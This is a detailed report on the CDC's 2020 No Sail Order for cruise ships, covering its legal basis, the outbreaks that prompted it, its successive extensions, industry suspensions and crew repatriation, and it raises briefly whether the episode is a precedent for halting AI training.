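# The CDC's No Sail Order: The Emergency Shutdown of the US Cruise Industry and Its Bearing on Halting AI Training

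## Cruise ships, federal quarantine law and the outbreaks of early 2020

On 14 March 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued the No Sail Order, an emergency order that suspended cruise ship operations in US waters because of COVID-19. The day before, the Cruise Lines International Association (CLIA), a trade group whose members make up about 95% of the industry, had announced that its members would voluntarily suspend operations for 30 days. Most companies expected to sail again in early April, according to Cruise Industry News' *CDC Cruise Ship Timeline* (2022). The CDC extended its order three times, then replaced it on 30 October 2020 with the Conditional Sailing Order, which let ships return to passenger service in phases, by permit. Florida sued over the permit system, and in 2021 a federal district court issued a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary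 block based on the judge's view of who will probably win the case. The injunction turned the Conditional Sailing Order into nonbinding advice for ships in Florida. It did not concern the No Sail Order, which had ended the previous October. Passenger cruises resumed in June 2021. The CDC moved to a voluntary program in January 2022. It ended that program on 18 July 2022, according to Misrahi's *All Hands on Deck* (2023).

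The No Sail Order lasted seven and a half months, and the rest of the cruise industry's 15-month standstill fell under the Conditional Sailing Order. The two orders are easily confused. Schuler (2022), in *CDC Ends Cruise Ship COVID-19 Program*, for instance, attributed all 15 months to the No Sail Order. The difference matters to anyone treating the episode as a precedent, including people who ask whether the US government could order companies to stop training the most capable AI models.

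### The industry

Ocean cruising is a large industry with few companies. *Public Health Responses to COVID-19 Outbreaks on Cruise Ships* (Moriarty, Plucinski and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 272 ships carry about 30 million passengers a year worldwide. Misrahi reports that by the end of April 2020, seven operators accounted for about 110 ships in US waters, or 95% of those the CDC's order then covered, so an agency could reach nearly the whole industry there by dealing with seven companies.

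Much of that industry is in Florida. The three largest groups, Carnival Corporation, Royal Caribbean and Norwegian, are based in Miami, and the country's busiest cruise ports are Miami, Port Canaveral and Port Everglades (in Fort Lauderdale). Florida therefore had more to lose from a shutdown than any other state.

Most cruise ships are registered in foreign countries such as the Bahamas and Panama, whose laws govern much of what happens aboard. Foreign registration became contentious during the pandemic. When the CDC first extended the No Sail Order, in the Federal Register (2020), it argued that companies operating foreign-flagged ships in international waters should care for their own crews and stop relying on American hospitals.

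Foreign registration also shapes the routes. The Passenger Vessel Services Act of 1886 forbids foreign vessels from carrying passengers from one US port to another. A foreign-flagged ship may leave Miami and return there if it stops at a foreign port on the way. It may end its voyage at a different US port only if it has visited a "distant" foreign port, which excludes Canada, Mexico, Central America, Bermuda, the Bahamas and nearly all of the Caribbean. Cruises from Florida therefore usually loop through the Bahamas or Mexico, and every return is an arrival from abroad. A state can regulate its own ports, but most of the voyage is outside any one state's authority. Because of the same law, foreign ships could not run their usual trips from Seattle to Alaska once Canada closed its ports to cruise ships, and Congress had to pass a temporary waiver in 2021.

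### Section 361 and the quarantine regulations

Federal quarantine law applies to nearly every cruise because nearly every cruise crosses a border. The central provision is section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which Congress passed in 1944. Subsection (a), printed in full in the U.S. Code's *Regulations to control communicable diseases* (2018), has two sentences, and most of the later legal argument is about how they relate to each other.

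The first sentence authorizes the Surgeon General, with the approval of the Secretary of the health department, to "make and enforce such regulations as in his judgment are necessary" to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. A 1966 reorganization transferred the Surgeon General's functions to the Secretary, and the current regulations assign the decisions to the CDC director. Read alone, the first sentence is very broad, because it has no list of diseases or time limit and the only test is what the official judges necessary.

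The second sentence lets the official carry out and enforce the regulations by providing for inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation and pest extermination; for the destruction of animals or articles so contaminated that they could dangerously infect people; and for "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary." The specific measures listed are all things a health officer does to a particular ship, cargo or animal. When Florida sued, the main dispute was whether "other measures" included suspending an entire industry.

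The remaining subsections are narrower. Regulations under section 361 may provide for detaining people only to prevent diseases that the President has named in an executive order. The list in force in 2020 included cholera, plague, pandemic influenza and severe acute respiratory syndromes, a category that covered COVID-19. Subsection (e) preserves state law except where it conflicts with an exercise of the federal power.

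Breaking a quarantine rule is a crime, but the CDC has no fleet and in practice depends on the Coast Guard to enforce its rules at sea, Misrahi explains. Section 365 of the same act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Quarantine duties of consular and other officers*, provides the basis for this by requiring customs and Coast Guard officers to help enforce quarantine regulations.

Section 361 authorizes regulations, so an order to a ship needs a regulation behind it. Three of them mattered in 2020:

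- 42 CFR 70.2 deals with spread between states. Under the text in the eCFR's *Interstate Quarantine* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations), the CDC director may step in on finding that a state's own measures are insufficient, and may then take whatever steps the director "deems reasonably necessary."
- 42 CFR 71.32(b) deals with arrivals from abroad. If the director has reason to believe that an arriving ship, aircraft or other carrier "is or may be infected or contaminated," the eCFR's *Health Measures at U.S. Ports* allows detention, disinfection, fumigation "or other related measures."
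- 42 CFR 71.31(b) lets the director hold a carrier until it has completed the required health measures, or admit it on stated conditions.

The CDC based the March order on sections 70.2 and 71.32(b). When it extended the order in April, it added section 71.31(b), which draws on an old piece of maritime law called free pratique.

Free pratique is permission for a ship to enter a port and operate there. A ship's master once requested it by flying a yellow flag, which signaled that the ship was free of contagion. The eCFR defines "controlled free pratique" as permission to enter, disembark and begin operations under stipulated conditions. In normal times cruise ships get clearance routinely. Misrahi, a CDC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the No Sail Order and its extensions in effect denied free pratique to every cruise ship at once. Misrahi adds that authorities historically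 did not treat a ship without pratique as detained, since it could sail on to a foreign port. On this reading, the government had closed its ports to the ships without seizing them. However, the CDC had not cited this power in the original order, and Misrahi's account makes the order look more traditional than it was.

### How the CDC had used no-sail orders before

Before 2020, no-sail orders were rare, and each applied to a single ship. They came from the Vessel Sanitation Program, which the CDC set up in the 1970s "as a cooperative activity with the cruise ship industry," according to the 2025 standards for the CDC's *Vessel Sanitation Program*. The program covers ships that carry 13 or more passengers on international voyages with a US stop, and its main concern is stomach illness such as norovirus. Inspectors board unannounced twice a year, spend six to eight hours checking water, food,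 ventilation and the medical center, and score the ship out of 100. Owners pay for the inspections, and the CDC's *Public Health Operational Inspections* (2024) lists current fees from $8,073 for the smallest ships to $64,584 for the largest.

A ship that fails an inspection can still sail, but the crew must correct the faults, and inspectors return within a reasonable period. The program recommends that a ship not sail only when there is an imminent danger to health. The CDC's *Cruise Ship Illness Frequently Asked Questions* gives the examples of a ship that cannot chlorinate its drinking water, keep food at safe temperatures, dispose of its waste or control an outbreak. If the company refuses to comply, the recommendation can become an order. Companies rarely refuse, and before COVID-19 the CDC had last issued a no-sail order in 2001.

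This arrangement depends on first finding something wrong with a particular ship. Misrahi calls this a "fail first" policy and argues that it could not work against the new virus. Two outbreaks on sister ships operated by Princess Cruises persuaded the CDC of this.

### The Diamond Princess and the Grand Princess

The Diamond Princess left Yokohama on 20 January 2020 with about 3,700 passengers and crew. Five days later a passenger with symptoms went ashore in Hong Kong, where doctors diagnosed him with COVID-19. The ship continued its voyage, and had made six stops in three countries by the time it returned to Japan on 3 February. Japanese authorities quarantined it in port, and from 5 February confined the passengers to their cabins. The crew could not isolate in the same way, because they had to cook, clean and run the ship.

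Moriarty and colleagues report that 712 of the 3,711 people aboard the Diamond Princess (19.2%) tested positive. Thirty-seven needed intensive care and nine died. Passengers mostly caught the virus before the quarantine began, whereas infections among the crew peaked afterwards. Almost half of those who tested positive (331 people) had no symptoms when tested, so a system that relies on spotting sick passengers would miss many infections. For a time the ship had the largest cluster of cases outside mainland China, and epidemiologists later used it as a natural experiment in how the virus spreads.

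The Grand Princess showed how an outbreak could pass from one cruise to the next. The ship sailed from San Francisco to Mexico and back between 11 and 21 February, then left the same day for Hawaii with most of the same crew and 68 of the same passengers. On 4 March a California clinician reported two patients who had been on the Mexico trip, one of whom had tested positive. A team flew out by helicopter the next day and took samples from 45 people with respiratory symptoms. Twenty-one tested positive, 19 of them crew. Moriarty and colleagues conclude that crew members probably caught the virus on the first voyage and gave it to passengers on the second.

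Five crew members had meanwhile transferred to three other ships, which had 13,317 passengers on board in total. The CDC held those ships under no-sail orders until it had reviewed their medical logs and the five had tested negative. It had also issued a separate order for the Grand Princess on 9 March. In the week before the nationwide order, the CDC was thus still issuing orders for individual ships and already having to track people who moved between them.

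The Grand Princess docked in Oakland on 8 March with 3,571 people aboard. By 21 March the CDC had 469 test results from them, of which 78 (16.6%) were positive. That percentage is a poor guide to the infection rate on the whole ship, because most of those aboard had no result on record. The counts were changing quickly, and the CDC's *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation* (2020) still listed 30 positive tests from the Hawaii voyage and at least six deaths from the Diamond Princess.

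Between 3 February and 13 March, officials confirmed about 200 cases among travelers who had returned to the United States from cruises, around 17% of all cases then reported in the country. Officials could see only the reported cases, and the true share was probably much smaller, because few Americans without a travel history could get a test in those weeks.

### Why the government could not keep doing this

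The federal government's handling of evacuees and cruise passengers explains much about the order that followed. It first flew in about 800 people from Hubei, the Chinese province where the pandemic began, and quarantined them. It then chartered flights to bring 329 Americans home from the Diamond Princess and quarantined them for at least 14 days. Later, it took roughly 2,000 passengers off the Grand Princess and sent them to federal sites, with the Americans going to four military bases.

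Officials used military bases for quarantine because they had few alternatives. The Public Health Service once ran hospitals that could hold people in quarantine, but the last of them had closed by the 1980s. Officials needed secure sites for people who had been exposed, hotels for those with mild infections and hospital beds for the seriously ill. They also had to supply food, laundry, prescriptions, interpreters and counseling. When they tried to house infected Diamond Princess passengers in an empty state-owned facility in Costa Mesa, California, the city obtained a temporary restraining order. The judge had not found that the government broke any law. But officials could not wait for the litigation to end before choosing a site, so the order worked as a veto, as the CDC later complained in a September 2020 rule.

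The CDC also had to complete paperwork to protect the rights of people in quarantine. Misrahi describes how the agency had to serve each person with a copy of the order within 72 hours, translated where necessary, reassess the order within another 72 hours, and offer a medical review. For the Grand Princess passengers who requested a review, it had to appoint a reviewing officer, find lawyers for those who could not afford one, assemble a record and hold transcribed hearings remotely.

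In the same September 2020 rule, the CDC judged that these quarantines may have slowed the virus but had used "unsustainable levels of government resources." The CDC was then arguing for a separate power to bar people from entering the country, so it had some reason to emphasize the expense of letting them in, but the numbers support its judgment. The three operations together placed about 3,100 people in federal quarantine or isolation. After the industry stopped, according to the Federal Register notice of April 2020, companies and governments had to bring more than 250,000 passengers ashore from over 120 ships. If even one in ten of those passengers had needed federal quarantine, the government would have had to house about eight times as many people as it had so far, in the same few weeks that hospitals across the country were running short of beds and masks.

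## What the No Sail Order commanded and how it was extended

The order of 14 March fills less than four pages of the Federal Register, and most of that is background on the virus and on cruise ships. The operative part contains a definition of the ships covered, two findings by the CDC director and eight numbered paragraphs. The CDC revised the order in April, July and September 2020. Each revision changed who had to obey it or what they had to do, so a claim about "the No Sail Order" may be true for only some months.

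### Which ships the March order covered

The order applied to commercial passenger ships in waters under US jurisdiction, including waters within a single state. It covered ships that could carry at least 250 people, including crew, and whose itineraries kept passengers or crew aboard overnight or for 24 hours. A large ship with only a skeleton crew aboard was still covered because the threshold was based on capacity. The order did not cover cargo ships, since the CDC thought the virus spread mainly from person to person and much less through objects.

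In a footnote, the CDC justified the threshold of 250 by citing evidence on mass gatherings, the difficulty of social distancing on fuller ships and the strain on hospitals. None of these reasons points to 250 specifically. The same order describes a Nile cruise with 171 people aboard, 45 of whom had confirmed infections, and transmission on six similar ships carrying about 100 people each. The CDC concluded that ships with moderate numbers aboard also carried a substantial risk. That evidence supports a lower threshold at least as well as it supports 250, and the number is probably best understood as an administrative cutoff.

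The order exempted ships operated by federal or state agencies and ships operating solely to provide essential services, such as medical care, emergency response, food, water or electricity.

A much larger exclusion covered any ship that "voluntarily suspends operations for the period of this Order." The CDC wrote that CLIA's members, who made up nearly all of the industry, had already done this, so on its first day the order bound only the companies that had not stopped on their own. Companies could not freely take on new passengers either way, but those that suspended their cruises avoided all of the order's other duties, including the rules on moving crew and handing over ships' logs.

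The March text also doesn't specify how long the order would last, although it refers to "the period described below." The CDC first gave an expiry date in April, when it stated in the Federal Register that the order had been due to expire on 13 April, 30 days after the director signed it.

### The eight paragraphs and the Coast Guard

Ship operators could let passengers and crew off only as the Coast Guard directed. They also needed its approval to bring crew back aboard, take on new passengers or crew, or "commence or continue operations." The CDC counted even minor activities as operations, such as shifting berths, moving to anchor and discharging waste.

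In port, operators had to observe whatever health precautions CDC staff directed. They also had to hand over passenger lists and logs, collect specimens for testing, and comply with any federal instruction to follow CDC recommendations. CDC guidance is normally advice, but this last requirement let officials make it binding on a ship without issuing a new order. The order still allowed officials to board, ships to take on supplies under supervision, and crews to do whatever kept the ship seaworthy and the harbor safe.

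The order worked more like a system of case-by-case approval than a flat ban. Its main prohibitions exempted anything the Coast Guard approved after consulting the CDC. The CDC supplied the legal authority and medical judgment, and the Coast Guard decided what a particular ship could do. Some arrangement like this was unavoidable, because a cruise ship with a thousand crew aboard still needs fuel, food, a berth and somewhere to put its waste.

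### The two findings

Each of the two regulations behind the order required the director to make one finding. Under section 71.32(b), the rule on arrivals from abroad, the director had to find that a carrier "is or may be infected." The March order said instead that cruise ships "are or may become infected," which is a weaker claim because any ship may become infected at some point. In April the CDC changed the wording to "are or may be infected," which matches the regulation.

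The difficulty remained after the change because the finding still concerned cruise ships as a class. The CDC had evidence about the Diamond Princess, the Grand Princess and a few other ships. For the rest, it relied on features that cruise ships share: small cabins, buffets, shared crew quarters, and crews who stay aboard from one voyage to the next and sometimes transfer between ships. It also noted that cruise passengers tend to be old. The median age on the Grand Princess's Hawaii voyage was 66.

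To support its finding under section 70.2 that state and local measures were insufficient, the CDC reasoned that the pandemic was "inherently and necessarily" international and interstate, so neither the industry nor any single state could control it. It did not examine what Florida, California or any other state had done. The argument has some merit, since the passengers on the Grand Princess's Mexico voyage came from more than 30 states and no one state could have tracked them all after they went home. But by the same reasoning, the CDC could make this finding and justify federal action against almost any contagious disease that travelers carry, however well the states were coping.

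### April: every ship, and a response plan

Within three weeks the exclusion for voluntary suspension had become a problem. About 114 ships with 93,000 crew were still in or near US ports, according to the April extension in the Federal Register (2020), and the CDC knew of 15 ships at port or anchor with known or suspected infections among the crew. Eleven crew members from two Costa ships had to be evacuated to a Miami hospital for life-saving care. Most of these ships belonged to companies that had suspended their cruises, so the March order did not apply to them.

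Martin Cetron, who ran the CDC's quarantine division, emailed the agency's leaders on 5 April, pressing them to cover all cruise ships and demand a response plan from each operator. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-controlled House panel, published the email in October 2022. Cetron told the panel that his team had evidence that voluntary compliance was inadequate. He also described resistance from other agencies, apparently including the Department of Homeland Security, and said he believed some of the delays had cost lives, though he gave no estimate. The delay was short. The CDC announced the extension on 9 April, and it took effect on 15 April. Taken literally, the dates leave a brief gap, since the March order expired on 13 April.

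The April order applied to "any cruise ship that was previously excluded" because its owner had voluntarily suspended operations. Its new definition of "operator" included both the captain and the company, so the CDC could hold either responsible.

The main new duty was a response plan. Operators had seven days from the signing of the order to write a plan for preventing and handling COVID-19 aboard, put it into effect and give it to the CDC and the Coast Guard. The plan was a condition of controlled free pratique, the conditional permission to enter port and operate, so an operator without one risked losing access to US waters. The CDC listed 14 elements that every plan had to cover. The most demanding were these:

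- enough medical staff and equipment aboard, including ventilators, to give a hospital level of care without sending patients ashore;
- other ships, supplied by the industry, to serve as hospital, quarantine and staff accommodation for a ship with an outbreak;
- commercial boats or aircraft for medical evacuations, and a hospital that had agreed in advance to take the patients;
- private transport home for crew, with no use of commercial flights;
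- daily reports of the number of people aboard and any rise in cases, and weekly reports on testing and hospitalizations.

All of this had to work anywhere in US waters "without resource burden on Federal, State, or local governments."

Much of the list resembles what the industry had offered, and the CDC appears to have taken the industry's first plan and made it compulsory. In that draft, *On Course*, CLIA promised to manage cases without burdening the government, said it could be ready within seven days, and committed five ships as temporary housing for infected or exposed people. On 3 April it drafted a second plan, for idle ships, which the CDC found too vague on critical care and on sending help to stricken ships.

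The April extension contained legal clauses that the March order lacked. The CDC stated that the order overrode conflicting state law, that criminal penalties applied, and that if a court struck down one part, the rest would stand. The extension also addressed the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the federal law on how agencies make rules, which usually requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and answer public comments. The CDC argued that the order was an emergency action under existing regulations, not a rule, and that even if it was a rule, the emergency gave "good cause" to skip this step. The CDC repeated this argument in July and September.

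### How the order could end

From April, the order would end on whichever of these came first:

- the expiry of the health secretary's declaration that COVID-19 was a public health emergency;
- a decision by the CDC director to rescind or modify the order;
- a fixed deadline, which in April was 100 days after publication, or 24 July.

None of these depended on infections falling below some level or on how well a company performed. An operator that did everything the CDC asked gained no right to carry passengers. In practice the deadline determined the timing, and the CDC replaced each later version on or shortly before its last day.

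An earlier version that the director signed on 8 April, CDC's *Modification and Extension of No Sail Order* (2020), allowed 120 days and let the director add up to 120 more, which could have extended the order to 11 December. The version published a week later allowed 100 days and dropped that option. Neither text explains the change. The shorter limit meant the CDC had to justify the shutdown again in the summer, when the pressure to reopen was greater.

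### July: crew outbreaks and ships abroad

By July few passengers remained on board, and the CDC's case for continuing the order mostly concerned the crews. CDC's *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation; Second Modification and Extension* (2020) reported 99 outbreaks on 123 ships between 1 March and 10 July, with 2,973 cases and 34 deaths. The agency's staff had spent an estimated 38,000 hours dealing with cruise ships since the March order.

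Laboratory tests had confirmed only 958 of the cases. The other 2,015 were suspected or probable, and the CDC's surveillance definition of COVID-like illness was broad enough to include some ordinary colds. Ships were also missing real infections. Four Royal Caribbean ships had reported no cases for at least 28 days, but 55 crew members tested positive when they went ashore in countries that required testing. As far as the CDC knew, only 20 of the 49 ships then operating or planning to operate in US waters had done any testing.

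The response plans had also gone badly. The CDC set up a maritime unit of 30 specialists and assigned two to each plan. Some plans did not specify quantities of protective equipment, did not isolate crew with symptoms, or kept buffets and gyms open. Some operators proposed to apply social distancing only while a ship was in US waters. Most plans needed two full rounds of review, and one needed seven. By 10 July, almost three months after the seven-day deadline, only Bahamas Paradise Cruise Line, with a single ship in US waters, had a plan that met every requirement. The CDC also reported possible violations by several large companies. It concluded that the industry was not ready to sail with passengers because it was struggling to look after idle ships. The inference is reasonable, though few hospitals on land could have met the CDC's standard in a week that April.

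The July order made several duties explicit conditions of entering and operating in US waters. Operators had to follow the CDC's guidance for crews and submit weekly illness reports. Those with approved plans also had to test their crews and follow a color code the CDC had introduced under the April order. A ship became "green" once it had gone 28 days without a confirmed or suspected case and had handled crew transfers and new arrivals correctly. Its crew could then socialize again and fly home on commercial airlines. On a "red" ship, crew had to stay in their cabins as much as possible when off duty. A green ship with a suspected case became "yellow" until test results came back.

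The CDC also dropped the general command not to "commence or continue operations" without Coast Guard approval. Operators instead had to keep passenger cruises suspended unless both the CDC and the Coast Guard approved, and the response plans now covered only crew. The new deadline was 30 September.

### The request for information

When the CDC extended the order in July, it also published a request for information with 28 questions for the public about how cruises might safely resume. Some were about how to reduce transmission at meals, shows, safety drills and shore excursions. The last two were about how the deaths and illnesses averted would compare with the cost of the measures, and whether each company should name an official who would accept legal responsibility for failures.

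The comment period closed on 21 September with almost 13,000 responses. Nine days later the CDC extended the order again, giving as one reason that it needed more time to read them.

The request did not satisfy the procedure that the APA normally requires, because the CDC had not proposed a rule for people to comment on. It also casts some doubt on the CDC's claim that the emergency left no time for public comment, because an agency that could collect comments for two months in the summer of 2020 could perhaps have published a draft rule in the same period.

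### September: a shorter extension than the director wanted

By late September, the complaints from July mostly no longer applied. All five operators that still had ships in US waters now had complete plans, and the CDC had checked 11 ships and found them following the rules. The agency therefore turned to two other kinds of evidence in its *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation; Third Modification and Extension* (2020).

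In one case, two crew members tested negative at home before flying to the United States to join the same ship. One was found dead in his cabin about nine hours after his quarantine began, and a sample taken after his death was positive. The other developed symptoms during quarantine and was the only one of 174 crew to test positive. Quarantine kept both men from mixing with the rest of the crew, which their negative tests before boarding would have allowed.

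The CDC also cited reported cases on cruises that had resumed abroad. On the Roald Amundsen in Norway, 41 crew and 21 passengers caught the virus over two voyages, and the company let passengers go home before it announced the outbreak. The other examples were weaker. One passenger tested positive on the Paul Gauguin in French Polynesia. On two AIDA ships in Germany, tests on arrival caught ten infected crew members, which could equally count as a success for screening. The operator of the SeaDream I said that its one case was a false positive. The CDC argued that even a single case required health authorities to trace and quarantine people. It did not say how many cruises had sailed without a case, so the examples cannot show how risky the restart was.

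The new deadline was 31 October, only a month away, which matched the end of the industry's own suspension. Axios' *Scoop* (2020) had reported on 29 September that the CDC director, Robert Redfield, wanted the order to run until February 2021. According to two members of the White House coronavirus task force, Redfield argued for this in the Situation Room that day, and Vice President Mike Pence, chairing the meeting, told him they would follow a different plan. Kaplan (2020), reporting for the New York Times, got the same account from a senior federal health official and gave the date Redfield sought as mid-February. A letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020) that October gave it as 15 February, but the letter relied on press reports, so it is not independent evidence.

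Redfield later confirmed anonymous officials' account that the White House had overruled him. He told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that "the Vice President made the decision" and that he had wanted the extension because "human life was dependent on it." He remembered asking for March 2021, but February, the date in reports from the time, is more reliable.

The motive is less certain. Health officials complained privately to Axios that the White House was protecting an important industry in Florida, a swing state, five weeks before a presidential election. The White House denied that politics played a part, and one senior official said the decision balanced public health and the economy. The Select Subcommittee reported that the decision followed lobbying by the industry and its allies, which is compatible with either account.

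The published order shows no sign of the dispute, although its reasoning fits a longer extension better than the one the CDC announced. The agency wrote that it had almost 13,000 comments to review and that it was too early to judge the health measures that panels of industry-funded experts were developing. Neither problem was likely to be resolved during the 31-day extension. The regulations give these decisions to the CDC director, but in this case the director signed an order that combined his own findings with an end date he had not chosen. When the extension ended, the CDC replaced the order with a permit system.

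### Three hard cases

The definition of a covered ship changed with each version, as the table shows.

| Version | Took effect | Deadline | Ships covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 14 March | 13 April | Ships for 250 or more in US waters, unless the operator had voluntarily suspended |
| April | 15 April | 24 July | All ships for 250 or more in US waters |
| July | 16 July | 30 September | The same, plus ships abroad whose operators intended to bring them back before the deadline |
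| September | 30 September | 31 October | The same, minus ships laid up continuously since before 14 March |

A ship with capacity for 240 people was outside every version of the order. The Wilderness Adventurer, a vessel for 60 people, was legally carrying passengers in Alaska that summer when one of them tested positive. The passengers were quarantined in a Juneau hotel, and the CDC acknowledged in a footnote that the ship was too small for the order. The CDC could still have acted against an individual small ship under its ordinary quarantine regulations. From July, the CDC measured capacity by the Coast Guard certificate in force on 16 July, so operators of larger ships could not avoid the order by having them recertified for fewer people after that date.

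The CDC repeatedly changed how the order treated ships idling with only their crew aboard. In March, the order excluded such a ship if its company had voluntarily suspended operations. In April, the CDC ended that exclusion but defined "operations" as actions that bring a ship into US waters or move it through them, so the owner of a ship sitting at anchor could have argued that it was not operating. In July, the CDC closed this gap by counting "layup," the minimum activity needed to keep a ship fit for later service, as an operation. In September, it exempted ships that had been in layup since before the original order.

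Under the March and April orders, a ship that left US waters was no longer covered. From July, the order also covered ships abroad if their operators intended to bring them back before it expired. Before returning, a ship that had left needed a complete response plan and 28 days of illness reports. The CDC had no practical means of inspecting a ship off Barbados, but it could refuse to let it back in. However, an operator that did not intend to return before the order expired had no obligations under it, and operators could easily say this because the deadlines were short. Carnival told the CDC in May and June that it had no ships in US waters and expected none before the order expired, and the CDC stopped reviewing its plan. Of the 108 ships in US waters when the April extension began, only 31 were still there on 28 September.

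## Who stopped the ships, and what the stoppage cost

Before the CDC director signed the No Sail Order, most of the cruise industry had announced it would stop sailing. It is harder to determine whether the companies or the government then kept the ships idle, and the answer changes between March and October 2020.

### The sequence of suspensions

On Friday 13 March, several cruise lines announced their own pauses before CLIA announced one for all its members, according to Travel Weekly's *Coronavirus*. The lines all planned to stop for weeks, with slightly different end dates. Travelpress' *Major Cruise Lines Alter Course* listed Carnival as stopping until 10 April, Cunard until 11 April, Holland America until 14 April and MSC Cruises until the end of the month.

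CLIA and the CDC then took turns postponing the restart date. Most of the dates below come from *Economic Impact of COVID-19 on the Cruise Industry on the Gulf Coast* (2020), one of a series of studies by the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping.

| Announced | By | No cruises until |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | CLIA | mid-April |
| 14 March | CDC | 13 April |
| 9 April | CDC | 24 July |
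| 19 June | CLIA | 15 September |
| 16 July | CDC | 30 September |
| 5 August | CLIA | 31 October |
| 30 September | CDC | 31 October |
| 3 November | CLIA | 31 December |

CLIA announced voluntary suspensions in March, June and August, each time before the CDC acted, but announced none in April. Travel Markets Insider's *CLIA announces third voluntary suspension of U.S. cruise operations* (2020) confirms that the August suspension was the third. CLIA's first suspension expired in mid-April, so the CDC's order was the only industry-wide halt in force for the nine weeks until 19 June.

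CLIA's June statement, in GCC Ports' *CLIA announces voluntary suspension of cruise operations from US ports* (2020), noted that the order would expire on 24 July. It said that CLIA's members had hoped to sail as soon as possible after that date but had concluded that they needed more time. The order therefore set the earliest date that the companies considered, and they chose a later one. Cruise Industry News' *Cruise Lines Halt October Sailings from U.S. Ports* (2020) reported that in August they again chose a later date, a month past the CDC's deadline. By the end of September, the CDC noted, seven lines had canceled US voyages beyond CLIA's date. Holland America had canceled everything until 15 December.

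### Why the companies stopped

These dates may not show that the industry chose to stop, because a company that expected the CDC to extend the order would also have cancelled cruises ten weeks past the order's end date. Cruise lines sell cabins months ahead, and by August the CDC had already extended the order twice.

In March, the companies may also have expected the government to force them to stop. The CDC and other federal agencies had been talking to CLIA since early that month, according to the April Federal Register notice, and the CDC had already held four ships in port. Stopping first also had a legal advantage, because the March order excluded companies that suspended voluntarily. In its short account of the talks, the CDC does not say whether officials had warned the industry that an order was coming.

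A third possibility is that cruising would have collapsed without any order. On 17 March the CDC advised all travelers to put off cruises worldwide. Australia announced a ban on arriving international cruise ships on 18 March, and Canada closed its ports to ships for 500 or more people the next day. In May, Canada extended its restrictions to 31 October and to overnight ships carrying more than 100 people. By 10 July at least 13 other countries and territories had restricted cruises, including Barbados, the Cayman Islands and Spain, according to the CDC. Since most US cruises need a foreign stop, foreign governments could halt them on their own, as Canada did with the trips from Seattle to Alaska. It is less clear that they would have halted Florida's cruises, because the CDC's list did not include the Bahamas or Mexico, although the list was incomplete.

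The best evidence on these explanations comes from places where governments let ships sail. CLIA's members resumed cruises in Europe during 2020 with local authorities' approval. In November a small ship outside the CDC's rules began a Caribbean season, and seven passengers caught the virus. If a lack of customers had been the main obstacle, companies would have had little reason to sail in Europe either. There was some American demand too. Misrahi reports that about 75% of respondents to the CDC's request for information wanted cruises to resume, though keen cruise passengers were probably more likely to reply. By late summer, government permission seems to have limited cruises more than demand did.

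Neither the European evidence nor a court ruling from the following year can settle what would have happened in March, when several governments closed their ports within days of one another. Defending the Conditional Sailing Order against Florida, the CDC argued that the state's losses came from the wider economy and from the independent choices of cruise lines and tourists. In *State of Florida v. Xavier Becerra* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected this argument. The judge saw no reasonable basis for thinking that the industry would stay in port without the order, partly because cruises were operating abroad. But that finding concerned a later order, at a time when vaccines were widely available.

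The No Sail Order probably kept few additional ships in port during its first month, but it had more effect as the months passed. The CDC extended it in July and September on the grounds that some operators did not belong to CLIA and had made no similar promise. Because the order bound every operator, a company could also stay idle without losing customers to a rival that resumed sailing early. By autumn the large companies were preparing to return, and federal rules largely determined when they could. CLIA described its November extension as voluntary, but by then the Conditional Sailing Order barred its members from carrying paying passengers without a certificate.

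### Getting passengers and crew home

Some of the last ships to bring the 250,000 passengers ashore arrived with serious outbreaks while other countries were closing their ports. The CDC eventually counted 92 confirmed cases on the Celebrity Eclipse, and 29 confirmed cases and five deaths on the Coral Princess. Because of outbreaks on cruise ships, the agency alerted health departments to more than 11,000 passengers whose contacts needed tracing, more people than it had identified through all its flight investigations since the pandemic began.

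The crews took much longer to get home. The CDC's April notice gives a figure of 93,000 crew, but it also gives regional counts that add up to 79,800 on about 95 ships, with 47,800 off the East Coast and in the Bahamas and 32,000 off the West and Gulf coasts. The CDC did not explain the difference. Many of the crew were hotel and hospitality staff, who were not needed on an idle ship.

While it was still reviewing the companies' response plans, the CDC let crew go home on several conditions. The company had to:

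- use private transport, which for most foreign crew meant charter flights;
- screen everyone for illness, and keep people with known exposure apart from the rest;
- make sure that everyone had a face covering;
- tell crew to stay home for 14 days after they arrived.

A company official had to sign an attestation that the company had met these conditions. Misrahi notes that a false attestation could bring criminal penalties.

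By 10 July the CDC had helped about 8,825 crew members leave under this system, 314 of them US citizens or residents. More than 14,000 were still aboard, four months after the cruises stopped. The CDC called the process "cumbersome and labor intensive" and blamed the shortage of charter flights, the cost to the companies, and countries that refused to take back their citizens. By 28 September the total had risen only to 8,990, about a ninth of the smaller April count. Most of the others probably left on ships that sailed out of US waters, or on commercial flights once the CDC rated their ship "green."

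The ban on commercial flights protected other travelers but kept crew longer on ships where the virus was spreading. The CDC also told companies to give each crew member a single cabin with a private bathroom, cancel social gatherings, and close crew bars and gyms. Norwegian said it could not at first give everyone a single cabin because too many people were aboard. It managed this only after some had gone home, so slow repatriation delayed the isolation the CDC wanted.

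An outbreak among the crew of the Disney Wonder lasted about ten weeks. After 15 April alone, there were 181 confirmed and 19 suspected cases. Disney explained that many infected crew had no symptoms, and that some in essential jobs had kept working until the results of ship-wide testing came back.

### Enforcement by letter

The CDC enforced the extended order mainly by writing to companies. Its first Notice of Potential Non-Compliance went to Holland America on 29 April, after a crew member tried to leave the Oosterdam in Los Angeles without the required attestation. Stopping that one person involved the CDC, the Coast Guard, Customs and Border Protection, two health departments and the Los Angeles police. Holland America blamed confusion between the ship's staff and local port agents.

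On 11 May the CDC wrote to all operators about alleged violations it had learned of from social media and other sources. It asked them to investigate and report in writing. Only Royal Caribbean, Virgin Voyages and CLIA did so. Virgin listed its own lapses. Royal Caribbean replied on 13 May that it believed it was complying fully. A week later the CDC received the company's attestations for 64 transfers of crew between ships, all of which had already taken place. Royal Caribbean first said that the crew members met the CDC's criteria for recovery from COVID-19. It later acknowledged that they had not, and said it had misread the guidance.

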